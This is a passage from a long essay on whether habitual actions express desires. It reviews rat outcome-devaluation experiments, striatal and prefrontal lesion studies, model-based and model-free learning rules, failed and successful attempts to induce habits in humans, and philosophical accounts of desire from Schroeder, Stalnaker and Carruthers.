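Repetition alone can't explain this pattern. Rats remained sensitive to devaluation after 500 lever presses made over two days, but not after 500 spread over ten. Rats that received most of their rewards free, with the lever out of reach, became insensitive even though they had pressed no more than rats that stayed sensitive. Adams's results suggest that exposure to the food is part of the explanation, though the rats given free rewards had also spent more days in the experiment.

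The effect of devaluation also depends on the rule for earning food. On a ratio schedule, a certain number of presses earns a reward, so a rat that works twice as fast eats twice as much. On an interval schedule, a press earns a reward only after some time has passed, so extra presses bring almost nothing. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that rats trained on ratio schedules pressed less after devaluation, while rats trained on interval schedules did not. The difference remained when they matched the chance that a press would be rewarded, or the time between rewards.

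Perhaps a rat keeps the food in mind only while it can notice that working harder brings more food. Nelson's experiments fit this idea. Habits appeared as the rats' pressing settled to a steady rate, and changing the schedule or the size of the reward after long training made rats sensitive to devaluation again.

Other results are harder to reconcile with a simple rule that practice makes habits. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on several actions and two rewards, and found that a heavily practised action was as sensitive to devaluation as a moderately practised one. Having a choice may help rats keep noticing the link between each action and its reward. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats working for alcohol on a ratio schedule were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although some individuals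 became less so. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats working for sucrose became less sensitive than rats working for grain pellets, although both groups pressed at similar rates. Each group had only five rats. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation.

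Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that researchers infer a habit from the absence of a difference between two conditions. But a rat may also keep pressing because it is confused, never learned what the lever did, or is exploring now that the food has stopped, and a small experiment may miss a real difference. A drop in pressing is therefore good evidence that a rat is acting for the food, but continued pressing is much weaker evidence of a habit.

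### Belief and desire

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed using such experiments to decide whether an animal's action is intentional. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, sets out their two criteria. An action meets the belief criterion if the animal shows that it knows how the action relates to its outcome, and the desire criterion if the animal shows that it wants that outcome. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) adds that the belief and desire must interact rationally to produce the action.

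Experimenters test the desire criterion by devaluing the outcome, and the belief criterion by changing what the action does. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson describes, rats pressed two levers for pellets, earning either 120 or 360 on each. Sugar solution then began to arrive free from time to time, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while those with more training pressed both equally, as if they had not registered that one now delayed the sugar.

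An action can look purposeful and still fail a test of whether the animal understands its effect. A pigeon that has learned that a light signals food will peck at the light. If the experimenters cancel the food whenever it pecks, the light stops predicting food and the pecking dies out. Once the pigeon stops pecking, food follows the light again, and the pecking returns. Allen and Bekoff, who are critics of Heyes and Dickinson, suggested that animals in such experiments still get enough food to go on believing that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the food comes on the trials when the bird doesn't peck. A bird that understood the arrangement would learn from those trials to hold back, but the pigeon starts pecking again because of them.

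If a rat passes the devaluation test, that is good evidence that the value it places on the pellets is separable from what it knows about the lever, because the illness changed the pellets' value without changing what the lever did. It is also evidence that the rat uses this value, since the change affected its pressing. But the rat's behaviour can't show whether the value is carried by one pattern of brain activity or spread over many circuits.

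### Tasting the food again

A rat can fail the test because the experimenter has not changed its desire as expected. Heyes and Dickinson report that a rat that learned to work for sugar solution while hungry changes how hard it works when it is thirsty instead only if it has previously had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty.

Animals learn what a food or drink is worth to them in their present condition by consuming it, a process called incentive learning. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for sugar solution in a single session and then became ill. Only rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness pressed less in the test. The coffee drinker might behave similarly if she fell ill one day after her morning cup.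 The next morning she would walk to the kitchen as usual, and she would stop going only after she had taken a sip and found the coffee revolting.

Rescorla found evidence that rats will work less for a reward after illness even if they haven't tasted it again. His rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After a single bout of illness associated with one of the rewards, they cut back on the action that had earned it. Balleine and colleagues noticed a difference in the equipment. In their own earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward. Illness had reduced panel pushing immediately, but it reduced lever pressing only after the rat tasted the reward again. Rescorla's cages had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step before the reward.

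To test this explanation, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar as the reward, half the rats received the lithium injection immediately and half six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first just as often. In another experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again made them perform the first action less often but did not affect the second.

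Balleine and colleagues conclude that two processes control an animal's behavior. Close to the reward, the animal responds directly to cues that predict it, much as the sodium-deprived rats went straight to the salt lever. Further away, its actions depend on the value it has learned by tasting the reward, which may be why sodium-deprived rats had to taste salt before they would work for it.

For the more distant actions, a rat seems to rely on a record of what the sugar is worth, and that record can be out of date with the current state of its body. This makes more sense if the brain stores an explicit value that other processes use than if desire is just bodily need, because a stored value can be wrong.

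### Two parts of the striatum

Damage to the striatum can make a rat's actions depend more on their outcomes or more on habit, depending on which part is damaged. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, for long enough to produce habits. Some of the rats had lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part, which receives its main input from areas for sensation and movement. After the experimenters made the rats averse to sucrose, those without lesions kept pressing, but those with lesions pressed less.

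Lesions in the dorsomedial striatum, the upper inner part, had the opposite effect. This part receives fibres from the prefrontal and parietal cortex. In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, rats pressed two levers for different rewards, which normally keeps them sensitive to devaluation. Rats with lesions toward the back of the dorsomedial striatum did not adjust their pressing after devaluation or after a change in what the levers did, so they failed the tests of both desire and belief.

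Killcross and Coutureau found a similar division in the rat's medial prefrontal cortex in 2003. Lesions in the prelimbic cortex made rats insensitive to devaluation even after little training, while lesions in the neighbouring infralimbic cortex kept them sensitive even after extensive training. When the same researchers temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex in rats that had already formed a habit, the rats became sensitive again. Nelson infers that habits suppress an animal's knowledge of what its action brings, without erasing it. A rat could therefore press the lever out of habit while its brain still held everything it needed to act on a desire.

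Control can also switch between the two systems. Watson and colleagues describe mice that pressed the same lever for the same pellets because of the pellets' value in one setting and out of habit in another. Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) report in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* that the difference in activity between the two parts of the striatum fades with long practice, so the clear division between them may not last.

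### Planning and stored values

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan offered an influential computational account of the two systems. One is a planner, which predicts what each action will lead to and looks up what that outcome is worth now:

value of pressing = probability that pressing brings food × current worth of food

The other stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each reward, r:

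Q ← Q + α · (r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of pressing and α sets the speed of learning. Researchers call the planner model-based because it uses a model of what leads to what, and they call the other system model-free.

Suppose every press brings food worth 10 and that resting is worth 1. After long training, both systems value pressing at 10. The experimenters then make the food worthless while the lever is out of reach:

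| | Planner | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing, after training | 1 × 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Pressing, after food drops to 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 10 |
| First choice in the test | Rest | Press |

The planner stops pressing at once. The stored value can't change until the rat presses and experiences the result. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the value falls from 10 to 9 after one press without food and to 8.1 after two, and it drops below the value of resting only after the twenty-second press.

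The example also shows why the test must not include food. Without food, the stored value falls at the same rate whether or not the rat still likes the food, so the two groups behave alike. If food did arrive, the stored value would stay at 10 for the rat that liked it and fall for the rat that didn't. The groups would then differ even though neither rat was thinking ahead.

The planner stores a value for the food itself, while the model-free system stores one only for pressing. Changing the food's value in the planner would affect every action that leads to food, including actions the rat hasn't tried since the change.

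### Habits without values

If habits are insensitive to an outcome's value, they may not represent value at all. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that planning and model-free learning both belong to the goal-directed system, because both choose by expected reward. Brain activity related to the two overlaps heavily, mostly in regions involved in goal-directed behaviour. On their account, a habit is a tendency to repeat whatever one has usually done in a situation.

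A simple version gives each action a strength, H, between 0 and 1. When the rat presses in a given situation, the strength of pressing there changes by

H ← H + α · (1 − H)

and the strengths of the other actions shrink. If α is 0.1 and H starts at 0, it reaches 0.1 after one press, 0.19 after two and about 0.88 after twenty. The rule contains no term for reward, so it makes no difference whether the presses brought ten pellets or none. At first, the rat presses because the goal-directed system chooses pressing. The habit system copies those choices and can later produce them itself.

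Miller and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between two actions. Action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did, until the odds swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better. The habit system kept favouring A until the agent had consistently chosen B for some time. The model also reproduces how habits strengthen with training and persist after the outcome is devalued.

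Adams's results are hard to explain on this account, since rats that had pressed equally often differed in their sensitivity to devaluation. The model might still explain them, because it also has a mechanism that sets how much weight each system gets. Free food weakens the link between pressing and eating, which could shift the weight towards habit. But Watson and colleagues noted that this mechanism also lets the model accommodate findings that at first seem to contradict it, and that the model had no direct experimental support. Support has since come from dopamine recordings in mice and from a human study, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, in which Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) found that choosing something more often strengthened the habit of choosing it.

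### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

In the rule for habit strength, 1 − H is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly its habits predicted it. It resembles the reward prediction error, but it measures how unexpected the action was rather than how unexpected the reward was.

The mice in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* heard a burst of tones and went to a left or right port for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording. It did not respond to the tones or to rewards larger or smaller than expected.

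The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go, and changes in their speed and turning did not fully explain the decrease. It was also smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal grew, although the movement was the same. These results are consistent with the signal measuring how poorly the sound predicted the action.

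To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice came to favour the side they had chosen during stimulation. The light did not bias their choice on the trial when it came on, and they did not seek out a place where they received it, so it seems to have strengthened the link between sound and action without being pleasant. Triggering release at the moment of reward had no such effect.

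A system that only repeats past choices can't discover which port gives a reward. In the researchers' model, this system alone kept choosing at random, but it sped up learning when combined with one that learned from reward. The results in mice matched the model. Silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but began to have a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time.

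These experiments did not include a devaluation test, so they don't show that the mice would have kept going to the port for a reward they no longer wanted. The tail is also a different region from the dorsolateral striatum, where lesions disrupted rats' habits, and dopamine in the tail responds to threats as well as movements. The researchers suggest that movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum, including the dorsolateral part, may carry the same kind of error. Their model leaves out the planner, and its reward-based half learns from rewards already received, so neither half could explain why a rat stops pressing for pellets as soon as it no longer wants them.

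## Do human habits express desires?

After long training, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food that now disgusts it. Many people have habits that seem similar, such as opening the fridge when they aren't hungry or picking up the phone with nothing to check. But psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to create such habits in people in the laboratory, and in some experiments, people who seemed to be acting out of habit may have been pursuing something they still wanted.

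### Training people like rats

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) were the first to reproduce the rat result in people. They asked 32 volunteers to fast for several hours, then lie in a brain scanner and press a button as often as they liked while an abstract pattern was on the screen. Pressing could earn M&Ms during one pattern and corn chips during another, with a reward becoming available every ten seconds on average. Half the volunteers trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the other half trained six times as long over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the task for three minutes without rewards.

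The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but the three-day group pressed for it about as much as before. The main analysis excluded one person with unusual results, but the difference was still significant with that person included. Over the three days, part of the putamen responded more and more strongly when a pattern appeared. The putamen belongs to the striatum and probably corresponds to the dorsolateral part that rats need for habits.

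No other published experiment had produced this effect of training in people by 2018, when de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts:

| People | Task | Less training | More training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
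| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earphone |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| 64 | Press a key to earn snacks | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |
| 51 | Press a key to earn snacks | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |

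In all five experiments, people responded less once the outcome had lost its value, and extra training made no reliable difference. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 per cent, while responses to the other signal fell by 2 per cent.

The two snack experiments closely copied the 2009 procedure, but without the scanner. In the second, people who had trained for three days agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to remember to do it. Their pressing had apparently become more automatic in that respect, but it still depended on which snack they wanted.

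Four laboratories then repeated the snack experiment with 306 people, after publicly registering their main analysis. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, report no significant effect of training in any of the five groups they tested. They then looked at individuals and found that 212 of the 306 hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill. They suggest that one day of the task may be enough to create habits in most people, so more training would have no further effect.

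Among the 199 people who had filled in questionnaires, those with less anxiety and worry seemed to become more habitual with training. Pool and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for brain scans tend to be less anxious than other volunteers, which might explain the 2009 result. But they had not planned the anxiety analysis, and a later study of 107 people found no such link.

Tests that change what an action does have been no better at detecting human habits than tests that change what its outcome is worth. *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans* describes three experiments in which people practised two responses for three days, one four times as often as the other. The experimenters then reversed the rule so that responding prevented the reward. People were no more likely to persist with the response they had practised more.

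### A game on people's own phones

Laboratory training may be too short and too unlike ordinary life to produce habits. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), Gera, Barak and Schonberg therefore put their task on people's own phones and let them play whenever they liked.

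In the game, 133 people landed a spaceship on a planet and tapped the screen twice to dig for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit took about ten seconds and cost a little gold, and about one in three turned up gold. On day 3 for one group and day 10 for two others, players saw a message that their warehouse was full, so any more gold that day would be worthless. On the days before and after, the message said the warehouse was half full.

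The long-trained groups cut back less. In the researchers' statistical model, later visits on the day of the full warehouse fell to about 12 per cent of the previous day's number after short training, and to 23 and 28 per cent in the two groups with long training.

This is the best evidence so far that people, like rats, become less sensitive to an outcome's value with training, but it is not very secure. The researchers' planned statistical model did not fit the data, so they chose another. An index of each person's sensitivity, also planned in advance, was almost the same after short and long training (0.47 and 0.45). Even the groups with long training cut their visits by about three quarters, so most of their playing still depended on the gold.

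### Habits that appear when people must hurry

People may form habits in the laboratory but suppress them when they have time to think. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019). They taught 22 people to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar letters. After 4,000 practice trials over four days, they swapped the correct keys for two of the letters. Participants learned the new rule in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one, so by that measure they had formed no habit.

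The researchers then had people respond in time with the last of four tones and varied how long before that tone the letter appeared. When people had about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds after an accurate response became possible, presses of the old key were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

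Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race in which the brain prepares the old response first and replaces it when the new one is ready. Let A be the probability that the old response is ready by a given moment, and B the probability that the new one is. If we leave out guesses and treat the two as independent,

P(old key) = A · (1 − B)

Suppose that at 450 milliseconds the old response is ready on 80 per cent of trials and the new one on 40 per cent. The person presses the old key when only the old response is ready, which happens on 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of trials. If at 1,000 milliseconds the old response is always ready and the new one is ready on 98 per cent of trials, the figure drops to 2 per cent. A person could therefore have a strong habit that rarely shows when she has enough time to respond.

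This is convincing evidence that practice creates a habit, but people wanted to press the correct key throughout the experiment, and only which key was correct changed. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of test with outcome devaluation after the same training. Over six days, 57 people learned whether to phone or cycle to each of four organisations on behalf of a character called Sam. The correct response earned points and a picture of either a face or a landscape. For 28 of the people, two organisations then swapped their preferred responses. The other 29 learned that Sam had become bored with faces or with landscapes, so they should no longer respond to the organisations that gave that kind of picture.

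After the swap, people made many old responses when they had less than half a second to respond, but the rate fell by about 19 percentage points when they had slightly longer. After the devaluation, people held back on about 83 per cent of the trials where they should have, even when they had the least time. When Rafei and colleagues adjusted for a general tendency not to respond, they found that time pressure made people less sensitive to the devaluation, but the effect was much smaller than after the swap. Their study had no group with little training, so some of the old responses at the shortest times may have been guesses. Still, practice seems to interfere much more when people have to make a different response than when they only have to withhold one.

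### Why else might someone keep responding?

A person who keeps pressing a button for a snack after eating a bowlful of it may still want it for later, since she knows nobody will make her eat what she earns. She may also think a high score will please the experimenter, or prefer pressing the button to sitting still. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried to remove such motives by replacing the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that stood for money. After training, they told 107 students that one of the two would now reduce their pay.

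As in most earlier studies, more training did not make people more habitual. But in this study, 71 of the 107 people strongly reduced their pressing for the devalued reward, and most of the other 36 reduced it somewhat. The reduction was strong in 77 per cent of the group with more training and 56 per cent of the group with less. If one day of the task were enough to make most people habitual, as Pool and colleagues suggested, we would expect far fewer people to show a strong reduction.

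Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the four-laboratory data and found that people whose liking for the snack had dropped less tended to change their pressing less. This supports their view that many supposedly habitual people still wanted the snack. But the correlation was only about 0.2, so remaining desire, at least as the ratings measured it, explains little of the variation. The method of sorting people also misclassified some of them in the new data. It labelled them insensitive to devaluation because they had hardly pressed for either reward during training, even though they never pressed for the devalued reward in the test.

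Forgetting and inattention can also look like habit. Before training, the people who played as Sam correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about which picture followed which organisation, but after six days they got only 79 per cent right. The experimenters corrected their mistakes before the test, yet those who had remembered less still tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued outcomes. Someone who cares only about points has little reason to notice whether they come with a face or a landscape, so she might act for the points throughout and still fail a test about landscapes. But losing track of the outcome may be part of how a habit forms, so forgetting is not necessarily a flaw in the experiment.

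A person may also be bad at using what she knows. De Wit and colleagues describe a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often keep responding for devalued outcomes. Their performance depended on how well they knew what each response led to, not on how well they knew which response went with each signal. This points to weak control by goals rather than unusually strong habits.

### How much of daily life is habit?

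In 2002, the psychologist Wendy Wood and her colleagues published diary studies in which people recorded once an hour what they were doing. They performed a little under half of the recorded actions almost every day and usually in the same place. This figure measures repetition in a stable setting, though people often quote it as the share of life that is habitual. It doesn't measure whether people are indifferent to the outcome. For example, most people who brush their teeth every night in the same bathroom also want clean teeth.

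Other studies come closer to testing whether everyday habits depend on what people want. When people have done something many times, their stated intentions are poor predictors of whether they will do it again. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there than people without the habit. In a meeting room, habit strength made no such difference. The popcorn was equally stale in both places, so the cinema itself seems to have prompted the eating.

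### A wrong turn on a day off

Suppose a man drove to the same office for eight years and then changed jobs. One Saturday he sets off for the beach. At a junction where he should turn right, he turns left towards the old office. Half a mile later he notices and swears. Did he in any sense want to go to the office?

The man's left turn seems to have expressed no desire. It fails Heyes and Dickinson's desire criterion, because he turned left although being at the office was worth nothing to him. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that places, times of day and earlier actions in a sequence can trigger a habit directly, without first activating a goal. Following an influential 1963 paper by Donald Davidson, many philosophers hold that a person who acts for a reason has a desire, or something like one, and a belief that the action will serve it. On that view, the man did not turn left for a reason.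 But the turn was more than a twitch. The philosopher Bill Pollard has argued that a habit can explain an action by itself, and that the action still belongs to the person because he could have stopped it.

The swapped-keys experiment supports this answer better than any of the devaluation studies. Participants knew the new rule and had nothing to gain from pressing the old key, but practice had made the old response available sooner than the new one. The man at the junction also had to do something, and his practised response was the wrong one. He had several seconds to respond rather than half a second, but he may not have used them if he was thinking about lunch. The same evidence suggests that he would be less likely to get into his car on a Saturday when he had no reason to go out, since people are fairly good at withholding a practised response altogether.

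Some philosophers think that a desire is a disposition to act. The man was disposed to turn left, so perhaps he had a desire. But if he had wanted to be at the office, he would have been disposed to get there by other roads too. Instead, he would probably have realized his mistake and driven to the beach if the left turn had been closed. The popcorn eaters' disposition was similarly narrow, since they didn't show it in the meeting room. We could still say that the man desired to turn left at that junction, but then we would have to say that someone who blinks at a puff of air desires to blink. If we count only dispositions to bring about an outcome in whatever way works, the man's disposition to turn left isn't a desire.

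The phone game is a less clear case, because people kept visiting the planet at times and places they chose. However, they always did so by opening the same app and making the same two taps. Nobody tested whether they would have looked for another way to get gold they couldn't keep.

The turn may instead have carried out a desire the man used to have. For eight years he wanted to get to work, and the habit grew out of that. In 1978, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver who lets his car coast downhill because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. The driver does nothing, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in. On a working day, the man may be guiding his habit in the same way. He turns left without thinking, but he wants to get to work and would correct himself if the road were blocked. A habit can also help someone pursue a goal. Kool and colleagues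 (2018) give the example of a person who routinely checks the traffic before leaving work.

Some evidence supports this kind of guidance. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people had 600 milliseconds to choose between actions, and a sequence they had practised sometimes helped and sometimes interfered. According to the researchers' computational model, at least half of them adjusted the habit's influence depending on whether it suited the current goal. So Monday's turn can express a desire to get to work even if the junction triggers it. On Saturday the same habit operated, but the guidance came only half a mile after the turn.

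That makes Saturday's turn rather like a monthly payment to a gym that someone no longer wants to use. The payment carries out an old decision and can't be explained without it, but it doesn't show that the person wants to go now. In Miller and colleagues' model, repetition alone builds habits, so the man's old desire matters only because it made him drive the route so often. A colleague who dreaded the office but drove there just as often would be as likely to take the wrong turn.

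Finally, the man may have had a goal that we have missed, such as avoiding roadworks or seeing whether his old firm had repainted the building. The snack experiments show that this is a serious possibility in general, although his swearing counts against it here. In 2023, Eike Buabang and colleagues proposed a subtler version, in which people who make such slips are pursuing a current goal but relying on old information about how to reach it. The man wants to get to the beach, and for a moment his brain uses outdated information that his destination is to the left. On this account, the turn expresses his desire to get to the beach.

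### Cues for things no longer wanted

In the experiments with swapped keys, such a mistake is hard to distinguish from a movement that the junction triggers directly, because both would produce the old response at the same moment. Another kind of experiment shows more clearly that the thought of an outcome can prompt an action. A person learns that one key earns popcorn and another earns M&Ms. In a separate task, she learns that a picture signals popcorn. When she later sees the picture, she favours the popcorn key, although she has never practised pressing it in response to the picture. Presumably the picture makes her think of popcorn, which then makes her think of the key.

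De Wit and colleagues report that this bias persists when people have eaten their fill of popcorn, even after very little training. Without the picture, the same people choose what they currently want. If this is right, a brain state can represent a particular outcome and steer behaviour towards it without reflecting the outcome's current value. Such a state would pass the tests of information and use as a representation of popcorn, but it would be odd to call it a desire for popcorn. The man might have turned left in the same way if one of his old firm's vans had just driven past.

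However, the people in these experiments may also have had a goal that the test didn't detect. In one study, smokers who had smoked as much as they wanted kept responding to cues for tobacco, perhaps because they knew they would want a cigarette later. Andreas Eder and David Dignath found in 2016 that cues stopped prompting people to seek a food once it had become aversive, and that devaluation worked less well when people could take the food home. So a cue may steer people towards an outcome they are merely tired of but not towards one that disgusts them, which looks more like a weak desire than no desire.

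The same method could help explain the wrong turn. Researchers could train people to press a different key for each of two snacks, make one snack disgusting, then swap the correct keys and force people to answer quickly. If a slip depends on thinking of the snack the old key used to earn, people should slip less often towards the old key for the disgusting snack than towards the other old key. If the signal triggers the movement directly, they should slip towards both equally often.

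## Which brain state would count as the desire, and must it be explicit?

A person who has eaten her fill of popcorn, but still presses the popcorn key when she sees a picture of popcorn, has either a weak desire for it or none. Brain recordings might not settle which, because the answer depends partly on what a desire is. Four of the main philosophical accounts count different brain states as the desire, and they differ on whether the desire must be explicitly represented.

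### Whatever the reward system treats as a reward

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued in 2004, and again with Nomy Arpaly in 2014, that to desire something is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward. They call something a reward if it triggers a learning signal that makes the behaviour leading up to it more likely to recur. In one of their examples, an inexperienced dancer steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or more likely the approval it showed.

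People usually recognise a desire by the action or the pleasure it leads to, but either can be missing. *Can machines have desires?* borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that can't move but hope for sunshine and dread storms. They seem to have desires without any tendency to act. Tan also describes heroin users in hospital who pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get a dose of morphine that users had rated as worthless, but would not do so for salt water. Schroeder and Arpaly conclude that action and pleasure are only typical effects of desire, and that the reward system is their common source. The Weather Watchers are awkward for this theory too, since nothing in the story suggests that they learn anything from sunshine.

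According to a review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his model treats desires as representations in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the hypothalamus. They count as desires because they can drive the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. The brain therefore has to be able to represent the thing wanted, but it doesn't need a separate state that represents the wanting. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, compares such a desire to a light bulb with a switch. The thought of coffee flips the switch and a learning signal follows, but the desire exists even when it is inactive, as the bulb does when it is off. On this theory, a coffee drinker's brain explicitly represents coffee while she is thinking of it, but her wanting it consists in how her brain is connected.

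Pober's main objection is that the theory identifies desires with the wrong part of the reward system. Suppose Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer buys a chocolate bar he adored as a child, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it sickly. Marge's reward system produces a positive signal and Homer's a negative one, so the theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate. Schroeder and Arpaly could reply that Marge always wanted something more general, such as food that tastes like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs qualified. That is possible, but it is an odd way to describe someone who had to force herself to take the first bite.

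Timing is a more serious problem. A desire is supposed to get someone to pursue a thing, but the signal that registers a reward comes only once she has it. Pober therefore identifies desire with the system's expectation of reward. Schroeder and Arpaly had rejected this option because expectations can be true or false and desires can't. Pober replies that the difference lies in how we should respond when the world doesn't match the state. Someone who expects sunshine in Boston tomorrow and wakes to cloud should give up the expectation, while someone who wants sunshine there should change the weather if she can.

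The revision makes desire more explicit, because an expected reward is a representation and can misrepresent. It also conflicts with Schroeder and Arpaly's account of addiction. They hold that drugs inflate an addict's expectation of reward beyond her real desire, so her behaviour exaggerates how much she wants the drug, and she deserves less blame for it. If the expectation is the desire, she wants the drug as much as her behaviour suggests, and any excuse must rest on other grounds.

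Both versions assume that all desires belong to one system. According to a review of the 2014 book, also in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, every desire might need the dopamine system to produce action, yet not be located there. A desire that comes from judging what would be best could start elsewhere and only pass through the dopamine system.

### A tendency to act

Most philosophers since Hume have treated desire as essentially a motivational state, according to *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017). For Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The coffee drinker wants coffee because she is disposed to walk to the kitchen when she believes there is coffee there, and to the café when she believes there isn't. This account explains why desires are so useful for predicting what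 people do, and it fits Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." It also applies easily to animals whose brains are unlike ours.

In 1993, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees. He doesn't enjoy it, doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good in a radio being on. Quinn thought this man doesn't desire to turn on radios, although the dispositional account of desire implies that he does. Many philosophers infer that a desire must also present its object as good in some way.

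Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker think we would find Quinn's man just as baffling if he told us that he sees great value in radios being on. They suggest he is baffling because he lacks a wider set of dispositions, such as a tendency to make long-term plans around radios. Maria Alvarez similarly argues that a desire shows itself in many ways, including action, speech and anticipated pleasure. Lauria and Deonna reply that strangeness is a separate matter from justification. A woman who did see good in turning on radios would have some reason to do it, however odd we found her, while Quinn's man has none.

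The man who turned left towards his old office on a Saturday was an easier case, because he would not have looked for another way to get there. Quinn's man might well look for another way to turn a radio on. If it were unplugged, he might hunt for a socket, and if its batteries were flat, he might buy some. He would then have a flexible disposition to bring about an outcome, but if asked why, he could still only answer "I don't know." Flexibility therefore distinguishes desires from simple habits, but perhaps not from compulsions.

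On this account, a desire is realized by whichever circuits produce the tendency, which could include the striatum, the premotor cortex and the hypothalamus together. The desire doesn't require an explicit representation. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* contrasts this account with the "Desire Box" picture, in which wanting something means having a sentence-like content stored in the right place. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that such pictures assume too much about how the mind is built. His argument is about belief, but it applies at least as well to desire, since neuroscientists can't yet say whether anything in the coffee drinker's brain resembles such a box.

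### An outcome with pleasure built in

In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, Carruthers proposes that a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. Many philosophers instead explain pleasure by desire, saying that an experience is pleasant if we want it to continue. Carruthers argues that this reverses the correct order of explanation. Someone who is pleased to have finished a tedious job doesn't want the finishing to continue, and doesn't want another tedious job.

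Suppose the coffee drinker wonders whether to go to the kitchen. She imagines the cup in her hand, and the parts of her brain that evaluate things respond with some degree of pleasure. Her brain binds this response to the image, so she represents the coffee as pleasant. If she imagines tea and the response is weaker, she has a basis for choosing. Carruthers thinks that the pleasure represents how good the drink is for her biologically, though she experiences the drink only as more or less pleasant. More pleasure represents more value, just as a higher column of mercury in a thermometer represents a higher temperature, so a desire can't consist only of a sentence in the head.

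This account explains how people can compare things as different as a holiday and a new sofa, and why Quinn's man seems to have no desire. It also requires more explicitness than the other three, because the brain must represent both an outcome and a quantity attached to it, and the decision process must use both. The OFC, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the amygdala are natural places to look for these representations.

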